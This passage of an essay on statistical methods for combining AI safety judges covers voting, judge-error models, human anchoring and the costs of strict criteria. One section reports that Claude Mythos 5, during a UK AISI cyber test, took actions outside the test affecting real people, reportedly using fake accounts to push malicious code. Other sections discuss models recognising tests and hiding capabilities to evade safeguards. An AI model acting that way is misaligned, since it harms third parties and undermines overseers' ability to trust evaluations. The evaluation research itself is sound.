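*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) applies a similar idea across metrics. A company shows that at least one metric has improved, with a correction for multiple tests, and that none of the metrics it wants to protect has worsened by more than a set margin. The test on the protected metrics is an intersection-union test and needs no correction to the error rate.

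To meet such a limit, the company has to show that any loss is small; a failure to find a large loss isn't enough. Chen and colleagues rejected a training method only if its 95% interval on one of three capability tests was entirely below the original model's. In all ten cases, the chosen method passed this check but lowered the score for following instructions. In five of them the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points, so those methods would have failed a 5-point limit. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, their check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

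## Combining evaluators who disagree

When several evaluators disagree, the lab can pool their verdicts, report them separately or ask for the reasoning behind them. The right choice depends on what the evaluators disagree about.

Evaluators judging the chatbot's answer to a request for help with a phishing website may disagree about a fact, such as whether the steps would produce a working fake login page. At least one of them is then mistaken, and pooling several verdicts can cancel out mistakes. If they agree that the steps wouldn't work but disagree about whether a willing but useless answer counts as harmful, the lab should report a result for each standard, because a vote can't settle what "harmful" should mean. If they agree on every label but disagree about whether the lower rate of harmful answers shows that the model is safer, they have to set out their arguments.

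### Majority vote

Suppose three judges each label 70% of outputs correctly and their mistakes are independent. On average, all three will be right on 34.3% of outputs (0.7³) and exactly two on 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority will be right on 78%. With five such judges, the majority would be right on 84%.

Majority voting lowers accuracy if the judges do worse than chance. If three independent judges are each right 45% of the time, their majority vote is right only about 43% of the time, and adding more judges of the same quality lowers the figure further. The Marquis de Condorcet described both effects in 1785.

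A good average can hide this problem. Suppose each of the three judges is right about 95% of plain answers but only 45% of answers presented as fiction, and the test contains equal numbers of both. Each judge's average accuracy is 70%. The majority is right about 99% of the plain answers and 43% of those presented as fiction, which gives 71% overall. Voting adds one point instead of eight, and it lowers accuracy on the answers presented as fiction, where the lab most needed help.

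Weak judges can also outvote a strong one. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, so the lab would do better using the best judge alone. If the lab knows each judge's accuracy p, it can weight each vote by log(p / (1 − p)). This is the best weighting if the judges err independently, each is equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs, and the two kinds of output are equally common. Here the weights are about 2.2 for the best judge and 0.4 for each of the others, so the weighted vote always matches the best judge's verdict.

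### How many judges the lab really has

If n judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the effective number of judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average score of n judges whose errors have a correlation of r is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 1.7, which is fewer than two judges with unrelated errors. Adding more judges at that correlation can never raise the count above 2, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows.

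In the example with fictional answers, the judges' errors have a correlation of about 0.30 because the judges find the same outputs difficult, not because they influence one another. With this correlation, the three judges count as 1.9 independent judges.

The lab has to calculate r from the judges' errors, which requires human labels. It can't use the correlation between their verdicts instead, because two excellent judges will agree almost all the time by both being right. The formula also describes only how much averaging shrinks the random part of the error. An error that every judge makes stays in the average, as the earlier cases of unanimous but mistaken judges showed.

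### The Dawid-Skene model

A simple majority vote gives every judge the same weight. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates how reliable each judge is from the labels alone. They had in mind doctors who record different answers for the same patient. The model assumes that every output is truly harmful or truly harmless and that each judge has a fixed sensitivity and specificity. A program then works as follows:

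1. It gives each output a provisional probability of being harmful, such as the share of judges that flagged it.
2. It uses those probabilities to estimate the overall rate of harmful outputs and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
3. It uses these estimates to recalculate the probability that each output is harmful.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

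The third step can overrule the majority. Suppose the program estimates that 40% of outputs are harmful. Judge A has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.98, so it rarely raises a false alarm. Judges B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8. Judge A flags an output and the other two don't. The chance of a harmful output with this pattern of verdicts is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.0448. The chance of a harmless output with the same pattern is 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.0077. The probability that the output is harmful is therefore 0.0448 / (0.0448 + 0.0077), or about 85%.

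Multiplying the judges' probabilities together is valid only if their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If they aren't, the statistical model can overestimate the accuracy of the wrong judges. Suppose judges B and C are the same language model under two names and always agree. The explanation that fits the labels best is that B and C are never wrong, because independent judges who made mistakes would sometimes disagree. The statistical model then treats their shared label as the truth and counts every disagreement by judge A as an error, even if A is the most accurate of the three.

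With three judges, this failure usually can't be detected from the data. Three yes-or-no verdicts can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent proportions. The model also has seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and the rate of harmful outputs), so it can fit the data exactly whether or not the errors are independent. A fourth judge raises the counts to 15 proportions and nine unknowns, which allows some checking of whether the errors are independent.

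The lab has only two judges, so it has three proportions and five unknowns. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed how two medical tests can be enough if doctors apply both to two populations with different rates of disease. The lab could treat the original and retrained models' outputs as the two populations, which would give it six proportions and six unknowns. But the method assumes that each judge has the same error rates on both models' outputs, and a safety intervention that changes how the model writes may well break that assumption.

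### Estimating judge effects

A hierarchical model works with the effect that each judge reports rather than with a single true label for each output. In its simplest form, the reduction measured by judge j is

μ + dⱼ + eⱼ

where μ is the average reduction across judges like these, dⱼ is how far judge j typically departs from that average, and eⱼ is sampling error. The standard deviation of the dⱼ is τ, the spread between analysts in the formula for averaging many analyses. A fuller version can add terms for each judge's strictness and for its behaviour on particular topics.

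The model moves extreme estimates towards the average, and it moves noisier ones further. Suppose the average reduction, μ, is 15 points, τ is 5 points and one judge reports 25 points with a standard error of 5. Noise then accounts for half the expected variance in that judge's estimate, so the model moves the estimate halfway to the average, to 20 points. The lab can also use the model to forecast the effect for a judge it hasn't tried. If μ and τ were known exactly, the true effect would be between roughly 5 and 25 points for about 95% of new judges of the same kind. With only two or three judges, though, the estimate of τ is very uncertain.

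The true reduction may differ from μ. If most of the available judges treat cautious language as safe, the average judge does too. The lab needs evidence from outside the panel to check whether μ is accurate.

### Anchoring the panel to human labels

The lab can get that evidence from a random sample of human-labelled outputs. Suppose a panel of model judges decides by majority vote and flags 28% of 2,000 outputs from the retrained model. People then label another 200 of that model's outputs, chosen at random. They call 24% harmful, while the panel flags 27% of the same 200. The panel's rate is 3 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 25%. The lab has to do the same for the original model.

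The panel adds more when it disagrees less often with the human labellers about individual outputs. The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of 3.0 points. If the panel and the labellers disagree on 5% of outputs, combining their labels lowers the standard error to 1.9 points, which would otherwise take more than 500 human labels. If they disagree on 15%, combining their labels lowers it only to 2.9 points.

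Evaluators often prefer to have people check outputs on which judges disagree. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* describes a human audit that deliberately oversampled disagreements and borderline cases, and warns that its results don't estimate rates in the whole population. Evaluators can use such a sample to estimate those rates if they record each output's probability of selection. If they label half of the disputed outputs and one in twenty of the others, each labeled output should count twice if it was disputed and twenty times if it wasn't.

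Evaluators who use human labels also have to decide how many people should rate each output. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes simulations at Google that varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. The simulations were based on real ratings of subjective qualities such as toxicity, including 123 people's safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations. The usual one, three or five raters per item were often too few to tell two models apart reliably, and evaluators often needed more than ten. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

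How a lab should divide its labels between more items and more raters per item depends on what it wants to know. Korn and Welty found that extra items help more when the aim is to match the majority's view, and extra raters help more when the aim is to capture the range of opinion. Sampling error explains the first result. With 1,000 labels and a harmful rate of 40%, one label on each of 1,000 outputs gives a standard error of about 1.5 points. Ten labels on each of 100 outputs could give about 4 points, because the lab has seen far fewer outputs.

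One label per output can't show which outputs divide people. If 60% of people would call an answer harmful, the majority of a five-person panel will still call it harmless about 32% of the time. With 11 raters, this happens about 25% of the time. For an answer like that, the 60–40 split is more useful than the panel's verdict.

### Mean, median and worst judge

The lab can calculate the effect under each judge and then summarise the effects, instead of pooling the judges' labels. Before summarising, it should correct each effect for that judge's error rates. The table gives invented figures for the reduction in harmful answers, in percentage points, for three training methods and five judges.

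| Method | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Mean | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | −8 | 12 | 16 | −8 |
| B | 11 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 48 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 7 | 1 |

Method C has the best mean, method A the best median and method B the best worst result.

Method C's mean is high because of judge 1's 48 points. Without judge 1, the mean is only 5.5. If the developers used that judge to train the model, the 48 points are poor evidence. The mean is most useful when the judges are about equally good and their errors are mostly random.

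The median would stay at 7 if judge 1 reported 480 points instead of 48. The median therefore protects the lab against one or two broken judges out of five, but it also hides the −8 for method A. If only judge 5 detects harmful advice presented as fiction, that −8 may be the most important number in the table.

The worst result across judges suits claims that must hold under every judge. As an estimate of a single effect, it is biased downwards. If the true effect were the same under all five judges and each estimate had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4 points, the lowest estimate would on average be 4.7 points below the truth. Adding more judges can lower the worst result but cannot raise it.

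For this table, a sensible report would give the median and the worst result, then explain why judge 5 disagrees about method A. Method A is the best choice if human labels show that judge 5 is wrong, but the lab should reject it if they show that judge 5 is right, whatever the other four judges report.

### Disagreement about the standard of harm

Checking judge 5 against human labels helps only if the judges and the people apply the same standard. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that model judges often don't seem to share one. They gave six judges two sets of chatbot replies. The first contained 300 replies to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for decisions about people, such as whom to hire, and the second contained 56 replies to requests about violence, crime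 and similar harms. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply, including whether it was safe, whether it was a refusal and whether it contained warnings.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the English replies about violence, alpha was 0.60 on whether the reply was safe and 0.90 on whether it was a refusal. For the English advice replies, alpha on safety was −0.04, although pairs of judges gave the same answer 74% of the time.

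Agreement of 74% can be no better than chance. As a simplified example, suppose five judges call every reply safe and a sixth calls 80% of them unsafe. Of the 15 pairs of judges, ten always agree and five agree on 20% of replies, so the average agreement is 73%. But about 87% of all the labels are "safe", and labels assigned at random in those proportions would match about 77% of the time.

In the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice replies unsafe, explaining that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. Most of the other judges' labels were "safe". Haiku was applying a stricter rule and hadn't necessarily misread the replies. A majority vote would have discarded that rule without anyone considering it.

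Judges also agreed less on the safety of the violence replies in Hindi (alpha 0.48) and Telugu (0.42) than in English (0.60). In one case from the advice set, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated a reply safe in English but rated its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings that the English version also lacked. That is an inconsistency within one judge rather than a rival standard. The study used machine translation and had no human labels, so it can't show which verdicts were right or how much of the difference came from the translations.

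If evaluators disagree as they did over financial advice, the lab should define both standards and report the effect under each. Suppose its training reduces the share of replies that give personal financial advice from 80% to 30%, while the share that contain false financial information stays at 5%. The average reduction of 25 points describes neither result. A bank that must not give unlicensed advice would want the training, but a company worried only about accuracy would have no reason to use it.

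Separate reports require judges that follow the definition they are given. Alloula and colleagues tested this by changing the definition. One version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted any mention of a listed category as unsafe, even in a neutral request for information. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but on average they changed about 5%. Their accuracy under the new definitions fell by up to 0.15. Leaving the standard definition out of the instructions made little difference to the judges' performance on it, which suggests that they were mostly relying on a view of safety learned in training.

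The judges adapted more than twice as well, though still imperfectly, when the researchers removed the word "safety" and asked them to sort the same prompts into classes 1 and 2 using the same rules. The lab could also use neutral labels. It should also test each judge on some outputs whose classification changes under the new definition.

### Expert judgement of research

Experts also disagree, especially about work whose results nobody has seen yet. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

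Before discussion, researchers agreed with the other pair about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time when the researcher reported strong confidence. Discussion seems to have helped most when it left a researcher sure of the answer, though there were only 65 such comparisons.

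The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least 2 points apart with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match those preferences 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% at maximum reasoning effort but only 48% at low effort. The other models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

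Pooling models would not help much here. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would reach 65% by majority vote, well short of 77%, and judges who are right 50% of the time would not improve at all. The models also shared some faults. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same research question, the models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, although the instructions warned against this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but there were only 18 pairs.

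The 77% isn't a ceiling on human judgement. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* points out that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the models had no web search. The figure also doesn't show how often researchers agree in general, because the benchmark leaves out the closest calls. It measures agreement with a researcher's preference, not whether the preferred project would have succeeded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads TasteVal, another test of research taste, but suspects that TasteVal may be more about experimental design. "Research taste" may therefore be another term that evaluators use for different standards.

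### The same results or verdict, for different reasons

Evaluators can agree on a result but disagree about its explanation. During a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Those models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the test.

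When evaluators disagree about whether training caused the improvement or the models recognised the test, they need an experiment that changes how much the situation looks like a test without changing the task. If training caused the improvement, it should carry over to ordinary use, but if the models recognised the test, it might not. Having more judges read the same transcripts wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

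Evaluators who agree on a conclusion can still disagree about the claims that support it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of the risk from misaligned models on eight claims. Three of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The report concludes that the risk of catastrophe was low.

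METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

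Counting the verdicts as two votes for "low" would overstate the evidence, because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the two assessments share nearly all their information. It would also hide a difference that matters for the next model, because limited capabilities are a reason for confidence only until a more capable model arrives, whereas effective safeguards might continue to work.

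A ballot with only "agree" and "disagree" also has no place for the positions METR took in two of its other reviews. The earlier one, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion, which is different from finding the conclusion false. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

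#### A worked case of the discursive dilemma

Suppose three evaluators must decide whether the risk from a model is low. They agree that the risk is low if at least one of three protections holds: the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, its training has made it trustworthy, or its safeguards would stop it from causing one. Each evaluator believes that a different protection holds.

| Evaluator | Too weak | Trustworthy | Safeguards work | Risk is low |
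|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cara | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

The evaluators all conclude that the risk is low, but a majority rejects each reason for thinking so. If they voted on each of the three protections and drew their conclusion from the results, they would conclude that the risk is not low. Philosophers call this conflict the discursive dilemma. It can arise even when each evaluator's views are consistent.

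An example with probabilities shows how much information the verdicts leave out. Suppose three evaluators each favor a different one of three protections, giving it a 90% chance of working and the other two 30% each, and the protections fail independently. Each evaluator then puts the chance that all three fail at 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 4.9%, so averaging their verdicts also gives 4.9%. But averaging their views of each protection first gives each one a 50% chance of working, and the chance that all three fail is then 12.5%.

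The right estimate depends on why the evaluators disagree, so neither average is automatically right. If each evaluator has carefully studied the protection they believe in and the others are guessing, the panel should use 90% for all three protections, which makes the chance of total failure 0.1%. If each has become too attached to the protection they work on and the outsiders are right, the panel should use 30% for all three, which makes the chance 34%. The evaluators could all report 4.9% in either situation. The chance could also be higher than any of these figures if the protections fail together, for instance because a model that hides its capabilities from evaluators can also evade the safeguards.

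Now suppose the company releases a stronger model, and everyone accepts that it is capable of causing a catastrophe. Ana's estimate of the chance that nothing protects against one rises from 4.9% to 49%, while Ben's and Cara's rise only to 7%. They no longer all rate the risk as low, although nobody has changed their mind about the training or the safeguards. Someone who had seen only their three votes for "low" could not have predicted this disagreement.

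Panel organisers can avoid losing this information by asking each evaluator for an overall verdict and, for each premise, a probability and the supporting evidence. They can then see which evaluator knows most about each premise and recalculate the risk when a premise changes. The division into premises also has to be open to challenge, because a different division can change the result. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no rule that treats all voters alike and all propositions alike can always turn consistent individual judgements into a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

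Outsiders can repeat the calculation only if they can see the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator who saw it might have reached the same verdict for different reasons, or a different verdict.

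## The costs of overly conservative criteria

If the lab accepts a training method only when every judge shows an effect, it will rarely adopt a useless method but will reject many useful ones. It can estimate how many useful methods it will reject before it runs any tests.

### How much power unanimity costs

Suppose the training works and the lab plans five independent tests, each with an 80% chance of detecting the effect. All five will succeed only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). With ten tests, the chance that all succeed falls to 11%. To have an 80% chance of passing all five, the lab needs about 96% power in each. With an error-free judge, distinguishing a rate of 40% from one of 20% at that power takes about 135 prompts per model, compared with about 80 prompts at 80% power.

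Tests that share the same outputs tend to succeed or fail together, which reduces the loss of power from requiring all of them to pass. The textbook chapter *Co-Primary and Multiple Primary Endpoints* explains that when a drug trial must succeed on two outcomes, the joint power is roughly the product of the separate powers if the outcomes are uncorrelated, and higher if they are positively correlated. If every pair of the lab's five test results has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of passing all five rises from 33% to about 51%. At a correlation of 0.8, it is about 63%. It reaches 80% only if the five tests always give the same result, which would make four of them redundant.

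One weak judge lowers the lab's chance of passing every test more than a long list of good judges does, because that chance can't exceed the chance of passing the hardest test. The measured effect shrinks in proportion to J (the judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1), so the number of prompts needed to detect it grows roughly with 1/J². If J falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the lab needs about 5.4 times as many prompts.

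In the running example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 measures a 20-point reduction as 14 points, and the lab needs about 190 prompts per model for 80% power. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.6 measures it as 6 points, from 52% to 46%, and the lab needs about 1,090 prompts per model. If the lab runs only 190, the second judge has about a 22% chance of detecting the effect. The chance that all the judges detect it can't be higher than that, even if the lab adds better judges. Correcting the rates for known judge error doesn't help, because the correction enlarges the margin of error by the same factor as the effect.

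### The extreme-bounds dispute

Economists argued about a rule like this for some twenty years. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) complained that economists fitted perhaps thousands of statistical models and published the one or two they liked. Leamer proposed extreme-bounds analysis, in which the analyst runs a regression with many combinations of control variables and reports the lowest and highest estimates of the effect. If the range includes zero, the result counts as fragile.

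Levine and Renelt (1992), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, applied the method to studies of why some economies grow faster than others. They kept a few standard variables in every regression and added up to three more from a pool. The bounds were the lowest estimate minus two standard errors and the highest estimate plus two. Almost every published result was fragile. One of the few robust results was the link between growth and the share of national income that a country invests.

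*I Just Ran Four Million Regressions* (Sala-i-Martin, 1997) argued that the extreme-bounds test was too strict, whereas some readers concluded that nobody could learn anything from this research. If an estimate varies at all widely, a researcher who runs enough regressions will eventually find one with the wrong sign. Sala-i-Martin kept three variables in every regression and tested 59 others, combining each with every trio of the remaining 58, for 30,856 regressions per variable. Of the 59 variables, 58 failed the extreme-bounds test. The exception was the share of a country's population that followed Confucianism, which is close to being a label for the fast-growing economies of East Asia.

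Sala-i-Martin instead looked at the whole distribution of results. For each regression, he calculated how much of the estimate's probability distribution lay on one side of zero, then averaged these figures, giving more weight to regressions that fitted the data better. A variable passed if its average was above 0.95, and 21 of the 59 did. The table shows five variables that failed the extreme-bounds test. Initial income was one of the three standard variables, which he tested separately.

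| Variable | Share of regressions where significant | Weighted score | Unweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial income | 99.98% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Equipment investment | 99.97% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rule of law | 92.04% | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Revolutions and coups | 2.81% | 0.995 | 0.696 |
| Growth in terms of trade | 0.05% | 0.511 | 0.628 |

Initial income was significant in all but 7 of 32,509 regressions. A rule that gives it the same label as growth in the terms of trade discards nearly all the information from the regressions.

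But the fourth row shows a risk in the replacement. The variable for revolutions and coups passed comfortably even though it was significant in fewer than 3% of regressions, because a few regressions that fitted the data well received most of the weight. Sala-i-Martin acknowledged that such a fit can be spurious. Without the weights, six of the 21 successful variables fall below 0.95 in the paper's table, although its text mentions only four.

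Hoover and Perez (2004), in *Truth and Robustness in Cross-country Growth Regressions*, compared Levine and Renelt's method with Sala-i-Martin's on simulated data, where they knew which variables mattered. Levine and Renelt's method had low power but produced few false positives, while Sala-i-Martin's had high power but produced many. A third method, which starts with a large model and removes the variables that the data don't support, had high power and a false-positive rate close to the intended one. Levine and Renelt were therefore right to distrust results that depended on the choice of controls, and Sala-i-Martin was right that one failure in thousands is a poor reason to dismiss a result. However, Sturm and de Haan (2005), in *Determinants of Long-term Growth*, found that the list of successful variables changed when they used methods less sensitive to outlying countries.

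#### One bad model among good ones

Ericsson's *The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis* gives a small example in which the extreme-bounds test rejects a sound result. The true effect of one variable is 1. A second variable has an effect of −3 and a correlation of 0.5 with the first. A regression that includes both estimates the first variable's effect correctly, and with 100 observations the estimate is more than eight times its standard error. A regression that omits the second variable gives about 1 + 0.5 × (−3), or −0.5. This wrong model makes the bounds include zero, so the test labels a true and precisely measured effect fragile.

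Two regressions can also agree closely and both be biased, if they omit the same important variable and it is correlated with the first variable. Ericsson concludes that how much a variation in estimates matters depends on its cause. If the correct model can explain why the wrong one gives −0.5, the disagreement is no reason to doubt the correct one. Likewise, the lab should give little weight to a judge's disagreement once human labels have shown where that judge goes wrong.

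McAleer and Pagan, in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, argue that extreme-bounds analysis is as arbitrary as the selective reporting it was meant to replace. The analyst no longer chooses which result to publish, but still chooses which variables go into the pool. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later agreed with Leamer about the problem but questioned his solution. According to The Incidental Economist's *Leamer’s EconTalk Interview*, they argue that economics became more credible more because of better research designs than because of sensitivity analysis.

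### The price of robustness

Caution involves a tradeoff in planning as well as in testing. *The Price of Robustness*, a 2004 paper by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, proposes a way to control it. The paper studies problems in which some of the numbers a plan is based on may turn out worse than expected. The planner chooses Γ, the number of these that can do so at once without the plan failing. When Γ is zero, the plan relies on the expected values, and when Γ is at its maximum, the plan still works if all the uncertain numbers turn out worse than expected. The "price" in the title is what the planner gives up for that protection.

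Suppose the lab employs people to review ten kinds of flagged output. Each kind usually takes 10 hours a week but can take 16 in a surge. The lab needs 100 hours of staffing for the usual load, 118 to cover surges in any three kinds, and 160 to cover surges in all ten. If surges are independent and each kind has a 10% chance of one in a given week, 118 hours is enough in about 98.7% of weeks. To cover the remaining 1.3%, the lab would have to pay for another 42 hours every week. The 98.7% figure depends on surges being independent, and a popular new jailbreak could cause several at once.

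The lab can also calculate how much average payoff it would give up by following the decision rules it considered earlier. In its payoff table, full deployment had an average payoff of 10 with equal weights. Maximin recommends the old method, which gives up all 10, while minimax regret favours limited deployment, which gives up 5.

Some measures of robustness build in more caution than the planner may realise. Jan Kwakkel and Marjolijn Haasnoot compared several in a 2015 flood-planning study, also titled *How robust is a robust policy?*. In their initial results, the simplest measure, inspired by the signal-to-noise ratio, led to very risk-averse plans. A measure of that type penalises variation even when it comes from unexpectedly good outcomes.

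### Error rates that depend on the stakes

Drug regulators face the lab's problem on a larger scale. They usually allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, whatever disease it treats. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what this chance should be to minimise expected harm to patients.

The analysts assume a drug has a 50% chance of working. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, whose harm they rate at 0.07 per person on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Rejecting an effective drug leaves patients with the disease, and that harm depends on its severity. Larger trials reduce both errors, but they expose more participants to drugs that may not work and delay effective drugs for everyone else. The analysts then find the trial size and approval threshold that minimize expected harm.

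For pancreatic cancer, with a severity of 0.71, the best false-approval rate is 27.9%. For cirrhosis of the liver it is 16.6%, and for prostate cancer, with a severity of 0.05, it is 1.2%. The best trial for pancreatic cancer is also smaller than the one for prostate cancer, with 1,027 patients per group instead of 2,414, because delay does more harm when the disease is severe. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that the usual 2.5% standard with 90% power would be ideal for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients.

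The exact percentages depend on rough assumptions, including a single severity of side effects for every drug and a single size of benefit. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The gap between the diseases is large enough to conclude, without precise inputs, that one threshold can't suit both.

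FDA draft guidance covers using Bayesian methods, which combine prior probabilities with trial data, to support the main conclusions about a drug's effectiveness and safety. But according to the commentary *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the draft's first approach to trial design is still to calibrate the trial to the conventional false-positive rate.

#### The lab's own threshold

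The lab can do a simpler version of this calculation. Suppose its training either does nothing or reduces harmful answers by 10 points, and the estimate has a standard error of 5 points. To minimise the expected cost of its mistakes, the lab should adopt the method if the estimated reduction is above

Δ/2 + (se²/Δ) × ln(p₀C₁ / p₁C₂)

Here Δ is the 10-point effect, se is the standard error, p₀ and p₁ are the prior probabilities that the method is useless and useful, C₁ is the loss from adopting a useless method, and C₂ is the loss from rejecting a useful one. The table uses even prior odds.

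| Lab's standard | Minimum estimated reduction | Useless methods adopted | Useful methods rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a useful method is 5 times as costly | 1.0 point | 42% | 4% |
| Both mistakes are equally costly | 5.0 points | 16% | 16% |
| Adopting a useless method is 5 times as costly | 9.0 points | 4% | 42% |
| Usual 2.5% error rate | 9.8 points | 2.5% | 48% |

The first row suits a method that uses little computing time and might prevent serious harm. A 42% error rate is acceptable there because most of those errors waste only a little computing time. The third row suits a method that makes the chatbot refuse many harmless requests. If a lab uses the 2.5% standard without considering the consequences of each kind of error, it is acting as if adopting a useless method were almost seven times as bad as rejecting a useful one.

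Requiring unanimity on top of that standard raises the cost much further. If five independent judges each had these error rates, only about 4% of useful methods would pass all five tests. Using the costs in the first row, with the cost of adopting a useless method set at 1, the lab's average cost per method would be 0.30 with the best threshold, 1.22 with the 2.5% standard and 2.41 with unanimity. Rejecting every method untested would cost 2.50, only slightly more than requiring unanimity, and adopting every method untested would cost 0.50.

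The calculation omits the possibility that the training makes the model worse. If that is plausible, the lab should add it as a third state, and the threshold will rise.

### Which way "conservative" points

The mistakes that a strict, or "conservative," test prevents depend on what it has to prove. A strict standard delays protection if a company adopts a safeguard only after robust proof that it works. It can also delay restrictions, when a regulator restricts a system only after robust proof that it is dangerous. If the regulator requires five independent tests to all detect the danger, and each has an 80% chance of doing so, it will fail to act against 67% of dangerous systems.

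The retrained model meets the company's 25% release limit under two treatments of unreadable verdicts but not under the third. With these same results, the decision depends on which finding must hold in every analysis. The company can't release the model if every analysis must show that it is within the limit, but the release goes ahead if every analysis must show that the model is over the limit before the company holds it back.

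A stricter test always favours the default action, which is whatever happens when the evidence is inconclusive. For example, the best guess in METR's October review of Anthropic's models was that the risk was low, but the evidence did not rule out misalignment. A developer required to rule out misalignment before release would therefore have to wait, while critics required to demonstrate misalignment to stop a release would get little help from the same review.

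An evaluator who sets a standard of proof should also say what will happen if the evidence falls short of it. A company can reasonably place the burden of proof differently for different decisions. If a safeguard is cheap and easy to remove, the sensible default may be to use it while testing continues. For a new and more capable model, there is a good case for putting the burden on the developer, who has the best access to the evidence and could otherwise benefit from not looking for problems.

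### What people do when a rule is strict

#### Choosing the list

Under a unanimity rule, adding a test can never make a claim more likely to be accepted. Suppose the lab has four judges with 80% power and the weak judge with 22%. If the tests are independent, a real effect has about a 9% chance of passing all five. Dropping the weak judge raises that to 41%. This may be good practice, since the judge was poor, but a lab could use the same excuse to drop a judge that is poor on average but is the only one that detects harmful advice presented as fiction.

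Someone who wants the claim to fail has the opposite incentive. A competitor, or a manager who doesn't want to pay for the safeguard, can propose one more specification and call it a robustness check. In Ericsson's example, one bad model was enough to make a sound result look fragile. If every specification must agree, people end up arguing about who may add specifications instead of whether the training works, which is a version of McAleer and Pagan's objection.

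#### Choosing the research

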